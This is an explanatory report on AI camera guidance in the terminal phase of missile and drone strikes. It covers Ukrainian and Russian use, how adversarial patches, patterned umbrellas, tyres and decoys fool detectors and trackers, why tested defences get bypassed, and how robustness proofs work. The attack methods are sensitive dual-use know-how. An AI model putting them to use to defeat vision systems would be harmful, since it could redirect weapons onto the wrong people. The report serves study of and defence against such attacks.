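# Provable robustness of AI vision guidance in the final phase of missile and drone attacks

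## How cameras and neural networks guide the last seconds of an attack

Some missiles and attack drones use a camera to steer themselves onto their targets during the terminal phase, the part of the flight from arrival in the target area to impact. Software repeatedly locates the target in the camera's picture and corrects the course. Much of this software relies on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise objects well in pictures that resemble their training examples, but an opponent who controls what is in front of the camera can sometimes make them err. Robustness is the ability to give the right answer despite such interference. Engineers usually measure it by testing attempts to fool the network. Provable robustness is stronger because it requires a mathematical proof that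 no attempt within a stated set can succeed.

Most public evidence on camera guidance in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Nearly all of these drones depend on a continuous radio link to a human operator, which is why armies want the guidance on board.

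### Why the guidance moved on board

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back, and many drones also need satellite navigation. Jamming drowns these signals in noise on the same frequency, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (early 2025), based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so that the pilot loses the picture during the final approach. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the zone in which Russian units jam or spoof the navigation of attack drones extends more than 50 kilometres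 beyond the front line.

Hills and buildings also cut the link between drone and pilot when the drone descends behind them, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. CSIS reports that the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which may be enough to miss a moving vehicle even without jamming.

Software that keeps the target in the camera's view needs neither the pilot's link nor satellites in the last seconds. Experts told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), that the principles are similar for missiles but the demands are much higher because missiles fly so much faster. Missiles also have less time to correct a mistake. A rival solution uses no artificial intelligence: the drone trails a thin optical fibre that connects it to its pilot and that no jammer affects. In 2024 and early 2025 both armies put much of their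 effort into this approach.

### Three uses of the camera

The phrase "AI-guided" covers three quite different uses of onboard vision, and they leave different decisions to a person.

In scene matching, the software works out the weapon's position by comparing the camera's view with a map or image that people loaded before launch. This method is used to navigate along the route and to make the last correction before impact. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses visual comparison with a map for that final correction. A person chooses the target location before the flight, and the software need not recognise what is there. Scene matching alone therefore will not detect a change in who or what is at the location. If a crowd has gathered beside a target building since planners chose it, the comparison can still succeed and the weapon will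 still arrive.

Last-mile autonomy begins later and is aimed at an object rather than a place. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it, and the software then completes the attack. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square closed around the truck as the software took over the flying. A person therefore still decides which object to attack and when. After that, the pilot's control depends on the link. With one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can make small corrections during the dive as long as the signal survives, but can do nothing under jamming. The attack then depends on the software tracking the same object, which it does not always do. A Russian Lancet-3 drone filmed in January 2024 left the armoured vehicle it had locked onto and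 hit a pile of debris.

In the remaining use, category selection, a person specifies a kind of target and an area or direction, and the software searches the scene and picks an individual object that fits. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes an example from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president: fly that way, and attack the first warehouse that looks like this one. People also decide when to launch, but the software chooses the particular warehouse. A weapon used this way meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, because once activated it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Last-mile autonomy does not meet the definition, because a person has already selected the target.

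In practice, last-mile autonomy can be hard to distinguish from category selection. Recognition software may only propose a target for a pilot to confirm. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, in the mid-range drones the ministry described in June 2026, the software recognises equipment from trained visual patterns, places a tracking marker on a valid target and then guides the dive. The ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Both statements can be true if an operator must approve the marker. If the operator can only watch and intervene, which Terekh calls "man-on-the-loop", a lost link removes the last human check. Someone observing the strike could not tell which arrangement was in use.

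It is uncertain how often anyone has used category selection against people or vehicles. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that, around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that both sides have the capability but do not use it widely. CSIS states in its 2026 paper that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difficulty may be that "end-to-end" is a demanding standard, which includes planning the route and choosing how to strike, whereas the American definition depends only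 on who selects the target.

### What the software computes

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A neural network applies a long chain of simple arithmetic operations to those numbers, using a great many adjustable values, often millions. During training, a program feeds the network example images labelled with the correct answers and gradually shifts the adjustable values to reduce its errors. After training the values usually stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function that gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same image. Nobody has written a rule for "truck" into this function, and nobody can simply read one out, but because the function is fixed, it is possible in principle to prove theorems about it.

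The simplest such function for present purposes is a classifier. It takes a whole image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Internally it computes a raw score *s* for each class, and a standard formula turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₖ))

Suppose a road-traffic classifier has three classes, and an image yields raw scores of 2.0 for truck, 1.0 for bus and 0.1 for tractor. These convert to shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the answer is "truck" with a confidence score of 0.66. That score means a 66 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked, on images of the same sort, that answers with this score are right about two times in three. The shares also add up to one whatever the image contains, so the classifier will split them among truck, bus and tractor even if the image shows a pond.

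An object detector marks where objects are in the image, usually with rectangles, and gives each a class and a confidence score. It discards rectangles that score below a chosen threshold, and if none remain, it has found nothing of interest. A higher threshold reduces false detections but makes the detector miss more real objects. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a figure for false detections. For instance, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that the ministry's Avengers software, which analyses drone video for commanders, finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment that appears in the streams, but the ministry gives no figure for false detections.

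A tracker follows an object through a video. Given a rectangle around the object in one frame, it finds the same object in the next, and the steering software aims at the rectangle's new position. The tracker need not know what the object is. Because each answer builds on the previous one, a small error can carry over and grow.

Of the three uses, scene matching may need none of these parts. Last-mile autonomy needs a tracker, sometimes with a network that helps keep the object's outline sharp. Category selection needs a detector and then a tracker. Military writers call this sequence of detection, classification and tracking automatic target recognition. A guarantee about a classifier therefore covers only one step of the sequence and does not directly apply to a drone that only tracks.

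### How widely armies use it, and how well it works

In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics develops AI guidance for drones, says Ukraine first used such drones on a large scale in March 2024. He says interest collapsed that June, after another firm had sold cheap kits without training and soldiers saw them miss, though he has a commercial reason to blame a competitor. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones built.

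*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with artificial intelligence or machine learning at scale by June 2025. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years and called it "raw". His drones had trouble homing on moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Bohdan, a drone pilot, told Euromaidan Press that the software coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said that it had trouble with trees, mistook puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles, and helped most when the target was already burning. Others in the industry found it useful mainly against fixed targets well behind the front, where there are fewer friendly troops to hit by mistake.

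Commonly quoted hit rates are much higher than this, and they deserve some suspicion. CSIS reported in early 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. It called this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the percentages imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The figures come from interviews, partly with people who make the systems, and "success" means reaching a reasonable radius around the target, not a particular point on it. The starting point of the count also matters, because a rate counted from lock-on leaves out every drone lost on the way and so makes the software look better than a rate counted from launch would.

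In 2024 an official told Reuters that AI guidance would raise hit rates to about 80 percent, from 30 to 50 percent under manual control, a forecast that GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeated. A year later, the summary of an article by Kirichenko (2025), published by the US Army War College, gave the same figures as an improvement already achieved. The forecast may have proved exactly right, but it seems at least as likely that someone restated it as fact.

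The claims became much larger in 2026. In August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that its forces use more than 70 systems with artificial intelligence and computer vision to strike targets, as LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported on the 18th. The count covers types of system, not drones or strikes, and the ministry's list of functions runs from navigation to target engagement. In September, the ministry claimed in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The news site Центр журналистских расследований reported the announcement on 8 September in *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026). The ministry gave no starting number, and the increase doesn't show that accuracy improved,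 because ten times as many guided drones at an unchanged hit rate would produce it. The ministry also has an interest in reporting success, since it buys and promotes these systems and wants them on every drone at the front.

The same announcement also gives the results of a test, which are firmer evidence. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, and needed two hits to pass. The drone had to acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed. The manufacturer of May 2025 had complained about these same conditions, so the technology has very probably improved, but three attempts are too few to establish how good it has become. A system that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing such a test, and one that hits 80 percent of the time has a chance of about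 90 percent. Six passes out of seven suggest that the group as a whole hits more than half the time, but they are weak evidence about any one product.

Sources with other interests also report growth, though they don't confirm the factor of ten. An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet drones at targets inside Russia in three months and that most of those strikes used AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The claim is specific, but it rests on one person. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for mid-range ones, which would place most of the change after the Institute for the Study of War published its assessment. Contrary to the general message of his own government's publicity, Beskrestnov said in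 September 2026 that Russia had scaled up the technology faster than Ukraine and was putting it on its cheapest drones. The cautious 2025 assessment was therefore probably right when it appeared, but it is now out of date on how many such drones are flying.

It is less clearly out of date on reliability. The ministry's published test criteria include no decoys, camouflage or attempts to mislead the camera, but Russian troops at the front have begun painting vehicles to confuse the recognition software. The ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and heat. That may be true of the decoys encountered so far, but a hit rate is an average over past scenes, and an opponent who learns what the software responds to will arrange different ones. This leaves open what anyone could prove about such a system when an opponent shapes the scene.

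## What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately arranged to make a model err, and that does make it err. Russian troops who paint vehicles to confuse recognition software are trying to create adversarial inputs, but they succeed only if the paint causes an error. An error on a scene that nobody arranged is an ordinary failure.

Ordinary failures can be just as deadly. CNA (2020), an American defence research organisation, describes a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on autopilot. The car did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a kind of scene missing from its training data. Nobody had placed the truck there to deceive the car. If someone had, the camera would have recorded the same image, but it would have been an adversarial input. Deciding whether an image is adversarial therefore also requires evidence about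 whoever arranged the scene. A mathematical proof about a set of images does not depend on that evidence, because it holds however the images came about.

### Camouflage, decoys, blinding and corrupted training data

Camouflage hides an object from observers in general, usually by making it blend into its surroundings. An adversarial pattern exploits what a particular network has learned, and may leave the object obvious to a person. The two overlap when someone chooses a paint scheme for its effect on software. Soldiers who hang a net to hide from human spotters may also defeat a detector without intending to.

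It is harder to say whether decoys count as adversarial inputs. A good dummy tank looks like a tank to people too, so a detector that labels it a tank has classified the image as well as anyone could but is still wrong about the object. For a weapon, the sensible standard is what is really there, so a decoy that fools the software is an adversarial input. Laboratory experiments mostly compare the network's output with a person's reading of the image, so they provide little evidence about good decoys.

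An adversarial input makes a network misread a picture without altering the network itself. Blinding a camera with smoke or a bright light does not count, because it removes the picture, and a detector that finds nothing in a blank picture has not misread it. Corrupting the training data is also excluded, because the attacker tampers with the examples from which the network learns, making the network faulty before anyone launches the weapon.

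An adversarial input can make a detector miss a real object, report one that does not exist, or give a real one the wrong class. A tracker may not assign classes, but the input can make it drift off its object or misjudge the object's size.

### Why a small change can move the answer

The road-traffic classifier described earlier gave an image a raw score of 2.0 for truck and 1.0 for bus. The margin between the two is 1.0, and the answer changes from truck to bus if the margin falls below zero. For very small changes to the image, a network usually behaves much like a weighted sum, so the change in the margin is approximately

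Δ*m* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is the change to the *i*th number in the image, and *w*ᵢ is the sensitivity of the margin to that number. Suppose the image consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, every sensitivity is either 0.02 or −0.02, and no number may change by more than 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. If the changes are random, about half raise the margin and half lower it, so they mostly cancel and the margin typically changes by only about 0.02. If every number instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0, from 1.0 to −1.0, and the model classifies the truck as a bus.

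The individual changes in random noise and in an adversarial input can be equally faint, but only the adversarial changes all push the network's output in the same direction. Ordinary photographs almost never vary in this coordinated way, so training on them does little to make a network less sensitive to it. This is why a network can cope well with rain, grain and blur and still fail against an opponent.

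A visible patch changes a small part of the picture a lot and leaves the rest alone. In the example, changing 200 of the 10,000 numbers by 0.5 each also moves the margin by 200 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2.0, although the approximation is less reliable for changes this large. This is why a guarantee that covers only faint changes does not protect against a patch, and one that covers only changes to a small area does not protect against faint noise across the whole picture.

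*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, on how much an attacker needs to know. The experiment used a simple classifier trained on a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. It was right 73 percent of the time on unaltered pictures. In a white-box attack, in which the attacker has an exact copy of the network, accuracy fell to 8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. In a black-box attack, in which the attacker has neither the network's design nor its training data and must practise on a substitute, accuracy fell to 18 percent, so secrecy kept accuracy only 10 percentage points higher. This probably understates the benefit of secrecy, because the pictures in this collection are very alike, and RAND suggests that the attacker's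 substitute may therefore have closely resembled the original.

### Faint noise, printed patches and altered scenes

The early experiments, which began in 2013, slightly changed every pixel of a digital image. Zhang and colleagues point out that an opponent in the field can rarely do this, because it requires access to the signal between the camera and the network. An opponent with that access could usually do something more damaging than adding noise.

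Researchers then moved the attack onto physical objects in the scene. In 2017 a group led by Tom Brown showed that a colourful sticker could fool a classifier if it was large enough, and in 2018 another group printed a patterned plastic turtle that a vision program classified as a rifle. Road signs became the standard example after experimenters made stop signs that a detector found but misclassified. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that an attack can survive printing and photography, but most of them came from fairly controlled settings, with few angles, distances and backgrounds.

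*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested adversarial patches in less controlled conditions. The team, at the non-profit MITRE Corporation, printed 60 patches on card about 10 inches across. Each was designed to make one of three public object detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and produced 1,011 pictures. The team counted a patch as successful if the detector reported any object at the patch's position with a confidence score above 0.30, and separately counted how often it reported the intended class. For comparison, the team also inserted the patches digitally into ordinary photographs. The success rates in the table cover all 60 patches, including those designed against a different detector from the one being tested.

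| Detector | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed | Intended class, digital | Intended class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

The patches lost half or more of their effect in the real world, partly because they filled less of the picture. The digital patches filled 5 to 25 percent of it, while the photographed ones usually filled about 2 percent. Among patches designed against Faster R-CNN that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the intended class in 7 percent of digital trials and 15 percent of photographs. It reported the intended class in all 11 photographs where a patch designed against it filled a tenth or more. Eleven photographs is a very small sample, and the results for the other two detectors are less clear, although larger patches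 generally did better there too.

The figures for "any object" probably overstate the effect of the patterns. Detectors often classified square patches as kites or books and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees, and Braunegg and colleagues suggest that bright colours explain the kites. An ordinary piece of colourful card might have produced some of the same errors. Without a success rate for such card, it is hard to tell how many of these detections were due to the adversarial pattern. The rates for the intended class are low, but they are better evidence of deliberate control.

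A photograph also cannot show how errors develop when the camera moves in response to them. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested this on civilian drones that follow a person at a steady distance. These drones move forward or back to keep the rectangle around the person at a constant size in the picture. When the person opened an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker drew the rectangle too small, as though the person were moving away, and the drone flew closer. The new position changed the next picture, and the error continued. The researchers built their own drone around trackers they had full access to, and report that every attempt drew it close enough for someone to capture it, crash it or interfere with its sensors. They also tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without access to the software, and in demonstrations these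 were also captured or crashed.

These tests mainly concerned distances of up to 20 metres, and they show that the attack can work but not how often. This particular error would not protect a weapon's target, because an attack drone is supposed to reach its target, not keep a distance from it. The experiment is still relevant to last-mile autonomy because the attack succeeded against a tracker without needing to make the software mistake a person for something else. The drone's movement also helped the attacker, although one might expect a pattern that works in one frame to stop working as the drone moves.

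An opponent can also alter the scene without printing any special pattern, for instance by covering an object, changing its outline or placing other things beside it. Such changes are neither faint nor confined to a small area, and they require no knowledge of the network. A proof needs a precise set of inputs, and these changes are much harder to describe that way than noise or patches.

### Tyres on bombers and a drone that left its target

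In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres laid over the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked repeatedly. Some observers thought the tyres were a shield against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse cruise missiles that compare their camera's view with stored images. This explanation is plausible because Ukraine had begun to use missiles with infrared cameras around then.

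A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that she had confirmed the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers, but the transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, supports a weaker claim. Moore was giving a "classic unclassified example" while discussing software that searches large amounts of imagery, and in that passage she did not mention Russia, missiles or anyone's reason for using tyres. Business Insider reported more cautiously that the tactic can confuse weapons.

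Moore's remark is therefore good evidence that tyres can have the required effect on some software, but not that Russia intended it. The remark also doesn't establish the effect on a missile, which may match images without a neural network. The intent has to be inferred from the timing and from other behaviour. For example, The War Zone notes that Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which would be hard to explain as armour. The tyres were probably at least partly an attempt to create adversarial inputs, though if their only purpose was to stop fragments, any confusion they caused was accidental.

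The Lancet-3 drone that left an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris is a much weaker case. The Institute for the Study of War mentions the footage among reported glitches in the drone's automatic lock, and there is no evidence that anyone arranged the debris to attract it. It is also unclear whether software was steering the drone. Freedberg's Breaking Defense article *The revolution that wasn't* (2024) quotes the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who called the claims about the Lancet's autonomy unverified. It also reports an independent analysis, published two or three weeks after the footage, which suggested that Russia had switched the AI guidance off. Videos from Lancet operators' screens show a box that follows the target and the words "target locked", but a viewer cannot tell whether the software is flying the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator.

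The tracker may have drifted, the operator may have made a mistake, or the debris may have resembled the vehicle. Deliberate deception is also possible, but nothing in the footage favours it over the other explanations. An investigator would need the drone's recorded images and control signals to establish what failed, and separate evidence about the people on the ground to establish intent. The impact usually destroys the drone's records, so many such failures will probably remain unexplained. Counts of known adversarial attacks in combat are therefore likely to be too low, and anecdotes about "fooled" drones may include many ordinary errors.

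### How practical such attacks are in war

Opinions differ widely about the danger. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately, and gives the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car classify a stop sign as a green light. RAND's researchers concluded that most attempts to hide objects from the US military with such attacks are infeasible, and that cheaper methods often work better.

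RAND's conclusion rests partly on a field test. The researchers drove a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They put printed patches on the Jeep and along its route, and ran the video through three detectors. To favour the attacker, they designed the patches with complete knowledge of these detectors. Digitally inserted patches reduced detection to nearly zero. The printed ones interfered with the detectors at low altitude, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. RAND compares its test with a real-world scenario in which the aircraft films from 25,000 feet up and about 250 kilometres away. It estimates that at such distances a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field.

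This is good evidence about surveillance, but it applies poorly to the terminal phase. A homing weapon keeps closing on its target until it hits, so it must pass through the distances at which the patches worked. How much this matters depends on speed. A drone diving at 30 metres per second covers the last 30 metres in one second, and an error by then may come too late to change where it lands. A slower drone or a larger pattern would leave more time. RAND's test does not show whether the error would come early enough, because its drone watched the Jeep and did not fly at it.

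RAND also calculates that, even if an attack succeeded in 99 percent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would still detect the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so errors are likely to cluster, and the gaps between correct detections could be much longer. Even a 3.3-second gap is long when the terminal phase lasts only seconds.

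RAND's scenario also includes other safeguards that a small attack drone lacks when it has a single camera and jamming has cut its link. In the scenario, people review each detection, and there are radar and radio intercepts that a printed patch does not affect. Even so, extra sensors do not fully solve the problem. RAND describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although it carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner. The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and discarded her earlier track each time.

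Other writers share RAND's scepticism about laboratory attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that these attacks often ignore operational conditions, and that breaking into the computer system is often more practical for someone who has access to it. It cites RAND's study in support, so it is only partly independent evidence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many and probably most adversarial attacks. Cyber defence does not help against a painted vehicle, because painting it requires no break-in. RAND also gives a reason to distrust the research literature. Its team reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some researchers had selected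 their best examples.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. RAND counts only AI-based techniques for fooling classifiers as adversarial attacks, and it examines only attempts to hide objects. It left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. It observes that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective, which is reassuring only if those tricks do not count as adversarial. They do count under a definition based on intent and effect, because a deception can make a drone hit the wrong object whether or not an algorithm designed it. The laboratory results probably exaggerate the danger from carefully computed patterns at long range, but that does not mean camera guidance is safe from deception at short range, where tyres, paint and dummies are cheap.

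### Why defences fail once opponents adapt

Software trained to detect adversarial patches may not learn what makes them adversarial. The best patch detector that Braunegg and colleagues trained reached an average precision of 0.94 on the APRICOT photographs, where 1 would be perfect. But a version trained on patches of random noise, with no adversarial pattern, also scored 0.94. Both had apparently learned to spot colourful, busy rectangles and discs, so an opponent who used duller patterns might well evade them, as Braunegg and colleagues warn. They also cite earlier work in which a detector trained on one kind of attack recognised weaker attacks but missed stronger ones.

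Researchers have repeatedly bypassed methods for detecting adversarial inputs. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported bypassing ten of them. More recently, researchers proposed checking whether a tracked object behaves consistently over space and time, and such checks caught earlier attacks on trackers. Xie and colleagues designed their own attack with these checks in mind and report that it evades them.

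The underlying reason is a matter of logic. Suppose that engineers try several attacks on 1,000 test images and the network answers correctly throughout on 900 of them. Its empirical robustness is 90 percent. Let *T* be the set of changes they tried and *S* the full set of changes open to the opponent, which includes *T*. Then

share of images correct under every change in *S* ≤ share correct under every change in *T*

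The true figure for these images could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent. If a new attack succeeds on 300 of the 900 images, the measured figure drops to 60 percent, and further attacks can lower it further but never raise it. Testing can therefore show that a network is weak, but even a long run of tests without a failure cannot show that it is strong against changes nobody tried.

Tests are much more informative about ordinary failures than about adversarial ones. Rain and dust do not become more frequent because a detector handles them badly, so a large, representative sample gives a fair estimate of future performance. But an opponent looks for inputs the tests missed and uses them as often as possible.

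Defenders can also adapt. RAND argues that once they discover an attack, retraining a network against that particular example is often trivial. In one of its simulations, small reflectors cut a radar detector's score from 57 to 32, and retraining restored it to 56. But updates can be slow, and Moore complained that if one takes six months, the opponent can replace the tyres with something else the next day. In the terminal phase the defender has no time to retrain, because the network normally stays fixed during the flight, even though people on the ground may have rearranged the scene since its last update.

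According to the law firm Baker Botts, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that available defences lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks. Researchers have responded partly by defending against whole classes of attack, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA did in its GARD programme, and partly by building certified patch defences, which come with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size.

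## What a proof of robustness states

A certificate against patches and a certificate against faint noise cover different changes, but both have the same form:

for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*), *f*(*x*′) has property *P*

Here *x* is an image, *S*(*x*) is the perturbation set, *f* is the network, and *P* is a condition on the network's output, such as "truck still has the highest score". *P* must hold for every image in *S*(*x*). If an image consists of 10,000 numbers and each may stay the same, rise slightly or fall slightly, the set has 3 to the power of 10,000 members, a number with more than 4,700 digits. No test could check them all, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

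### The parts of the statement

The model *f* is one particular network with fixed weights. If engineers retrain it, the proof no longer applies, even if the new version does better in every test. They must also state where *f* begins and ends, because a camera system usually adjusts the image before the network receives it and processes the network's output afterwards. A proof about the network alone does not cover those steps.

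The set *S*(*x*) limits how much the image *x* may change. For faint noise it is usually a box in which each number in the image may rise or fall by at most a small amount ε. Digital pictures commonly record brightness in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a change of 1/255 is one level. Because the set surrounds one image, the proof covers only that image, not trucks in general, and each video frame needs its own proof. Certified accuracy is a share of test images, so it predicts performance on new images only as far as they resemble the test images.

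The property *P* is usually that the class stays the same. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines robustness this way and does not require the class to be correct. A network that classifies a truck as a bus can have a valid certificate that it will keep doing so. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified images that the network also classifies correctly. A tracker that assigns no classes needs a different property, for instance that its rectangle stays within a stated distance of the object.

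Some guarantees also allow a probability of error, and their strength depends heavily on where that probability comes from. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image. Its sampling may lead to a wrong result, but the guarantee covers every change in the perturbation set. Other methods test a random sample of changes from the set and conclude that another random change would very probably have the same effect. This is a much weaker guarantee against an opponent, who does not choose changes at random. In the earlier truck example, coordinated changes reversed an answer that random ones hardly affected, so a guarantee about random changes could be almost certain to hold and still not protect against an opponent.

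The remaining part consists of assumptions about the world. No theorem can establish that an opponent will make only the changes the proof covers. If the proof covers changes of up to 1/255 and someone repaints the truck, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. A camera in flight also receives only the altered picture *x*′, never the clean picture *x*. This is less of a problem for faint noise, because if *x*′ lies within ε of *x*, then *x* lies within ε of *x*′. A certificate for *x*′ therefore shows that the clean picture would have produced the same answer, provided the opponent changed no number by more than ε.

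### Certificates compared with tests

Empirical robustness can only overstate how well a network withstands the changes in a set. Certified accuracy can only understate it, because a proof may fail although the network is robust. For the same images, the same set and a deterministic proof,

certified accuracy ≤ share of images correct under every change in *S* ≤ empirical robustness

The difference between the outer figures can be large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that prove or disprove properties of networks. One of its benchmarks comes from classifiers trained in a way that made proofs easier. The leading program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

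One network classified 83.5 percent of the unaltered images correctly, and the program certified 66.0 percent against changes of up to 2/255. It ran out of time on another 6.6 percent, so the share of images on which the network is robust lies between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. A wider version of the network, with more neurons in each layer, classified 85.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly. The program certified only 60.3 percent for this version and left 14.3 percent undecided, so its robust share lies between 60.3 and 74.6 percent. The wider network's lower certified accuracy may therefore mean only that it is harder to analyse, not that it is less robust. Someone who needs a guarantee still has to treat the undecided images as unprotected.

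Accuracy falls further with larger perturbation sets. Two networks trained for changes of up to 8/255, still a small change in brightness, classified only about 57 percent of the unaltered images correctly, and about 35 percent of the images had certificates.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

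Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an ordinary search for attacks is also complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds nothing. If no successful attack exists, the search cannot find one, so it correctly returns "true". But it is not sound, because it may miss an attack that exists. Soundness therefore separates a certificate from a test. The certificates from a sound but incomplete verifier can still be trusted, although some robust images will not receive one.

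### Proving a bound on a toy network

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a range that certainly contains it and carries the ranges forward from the input to the output. The following toy network has two inputs and two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

score = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.2

The operation max(0, *z*), called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many real networks use it. Suppose a positive score means "truck". At *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the neurons output 0.4 and 0.3, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is "truck".

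If each input can change by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the largest is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so *h*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In the same way, *h*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Adding the ranges and subtracting 0.2 puts the score between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is always positive, which proves that no change of this size can alter the answer.

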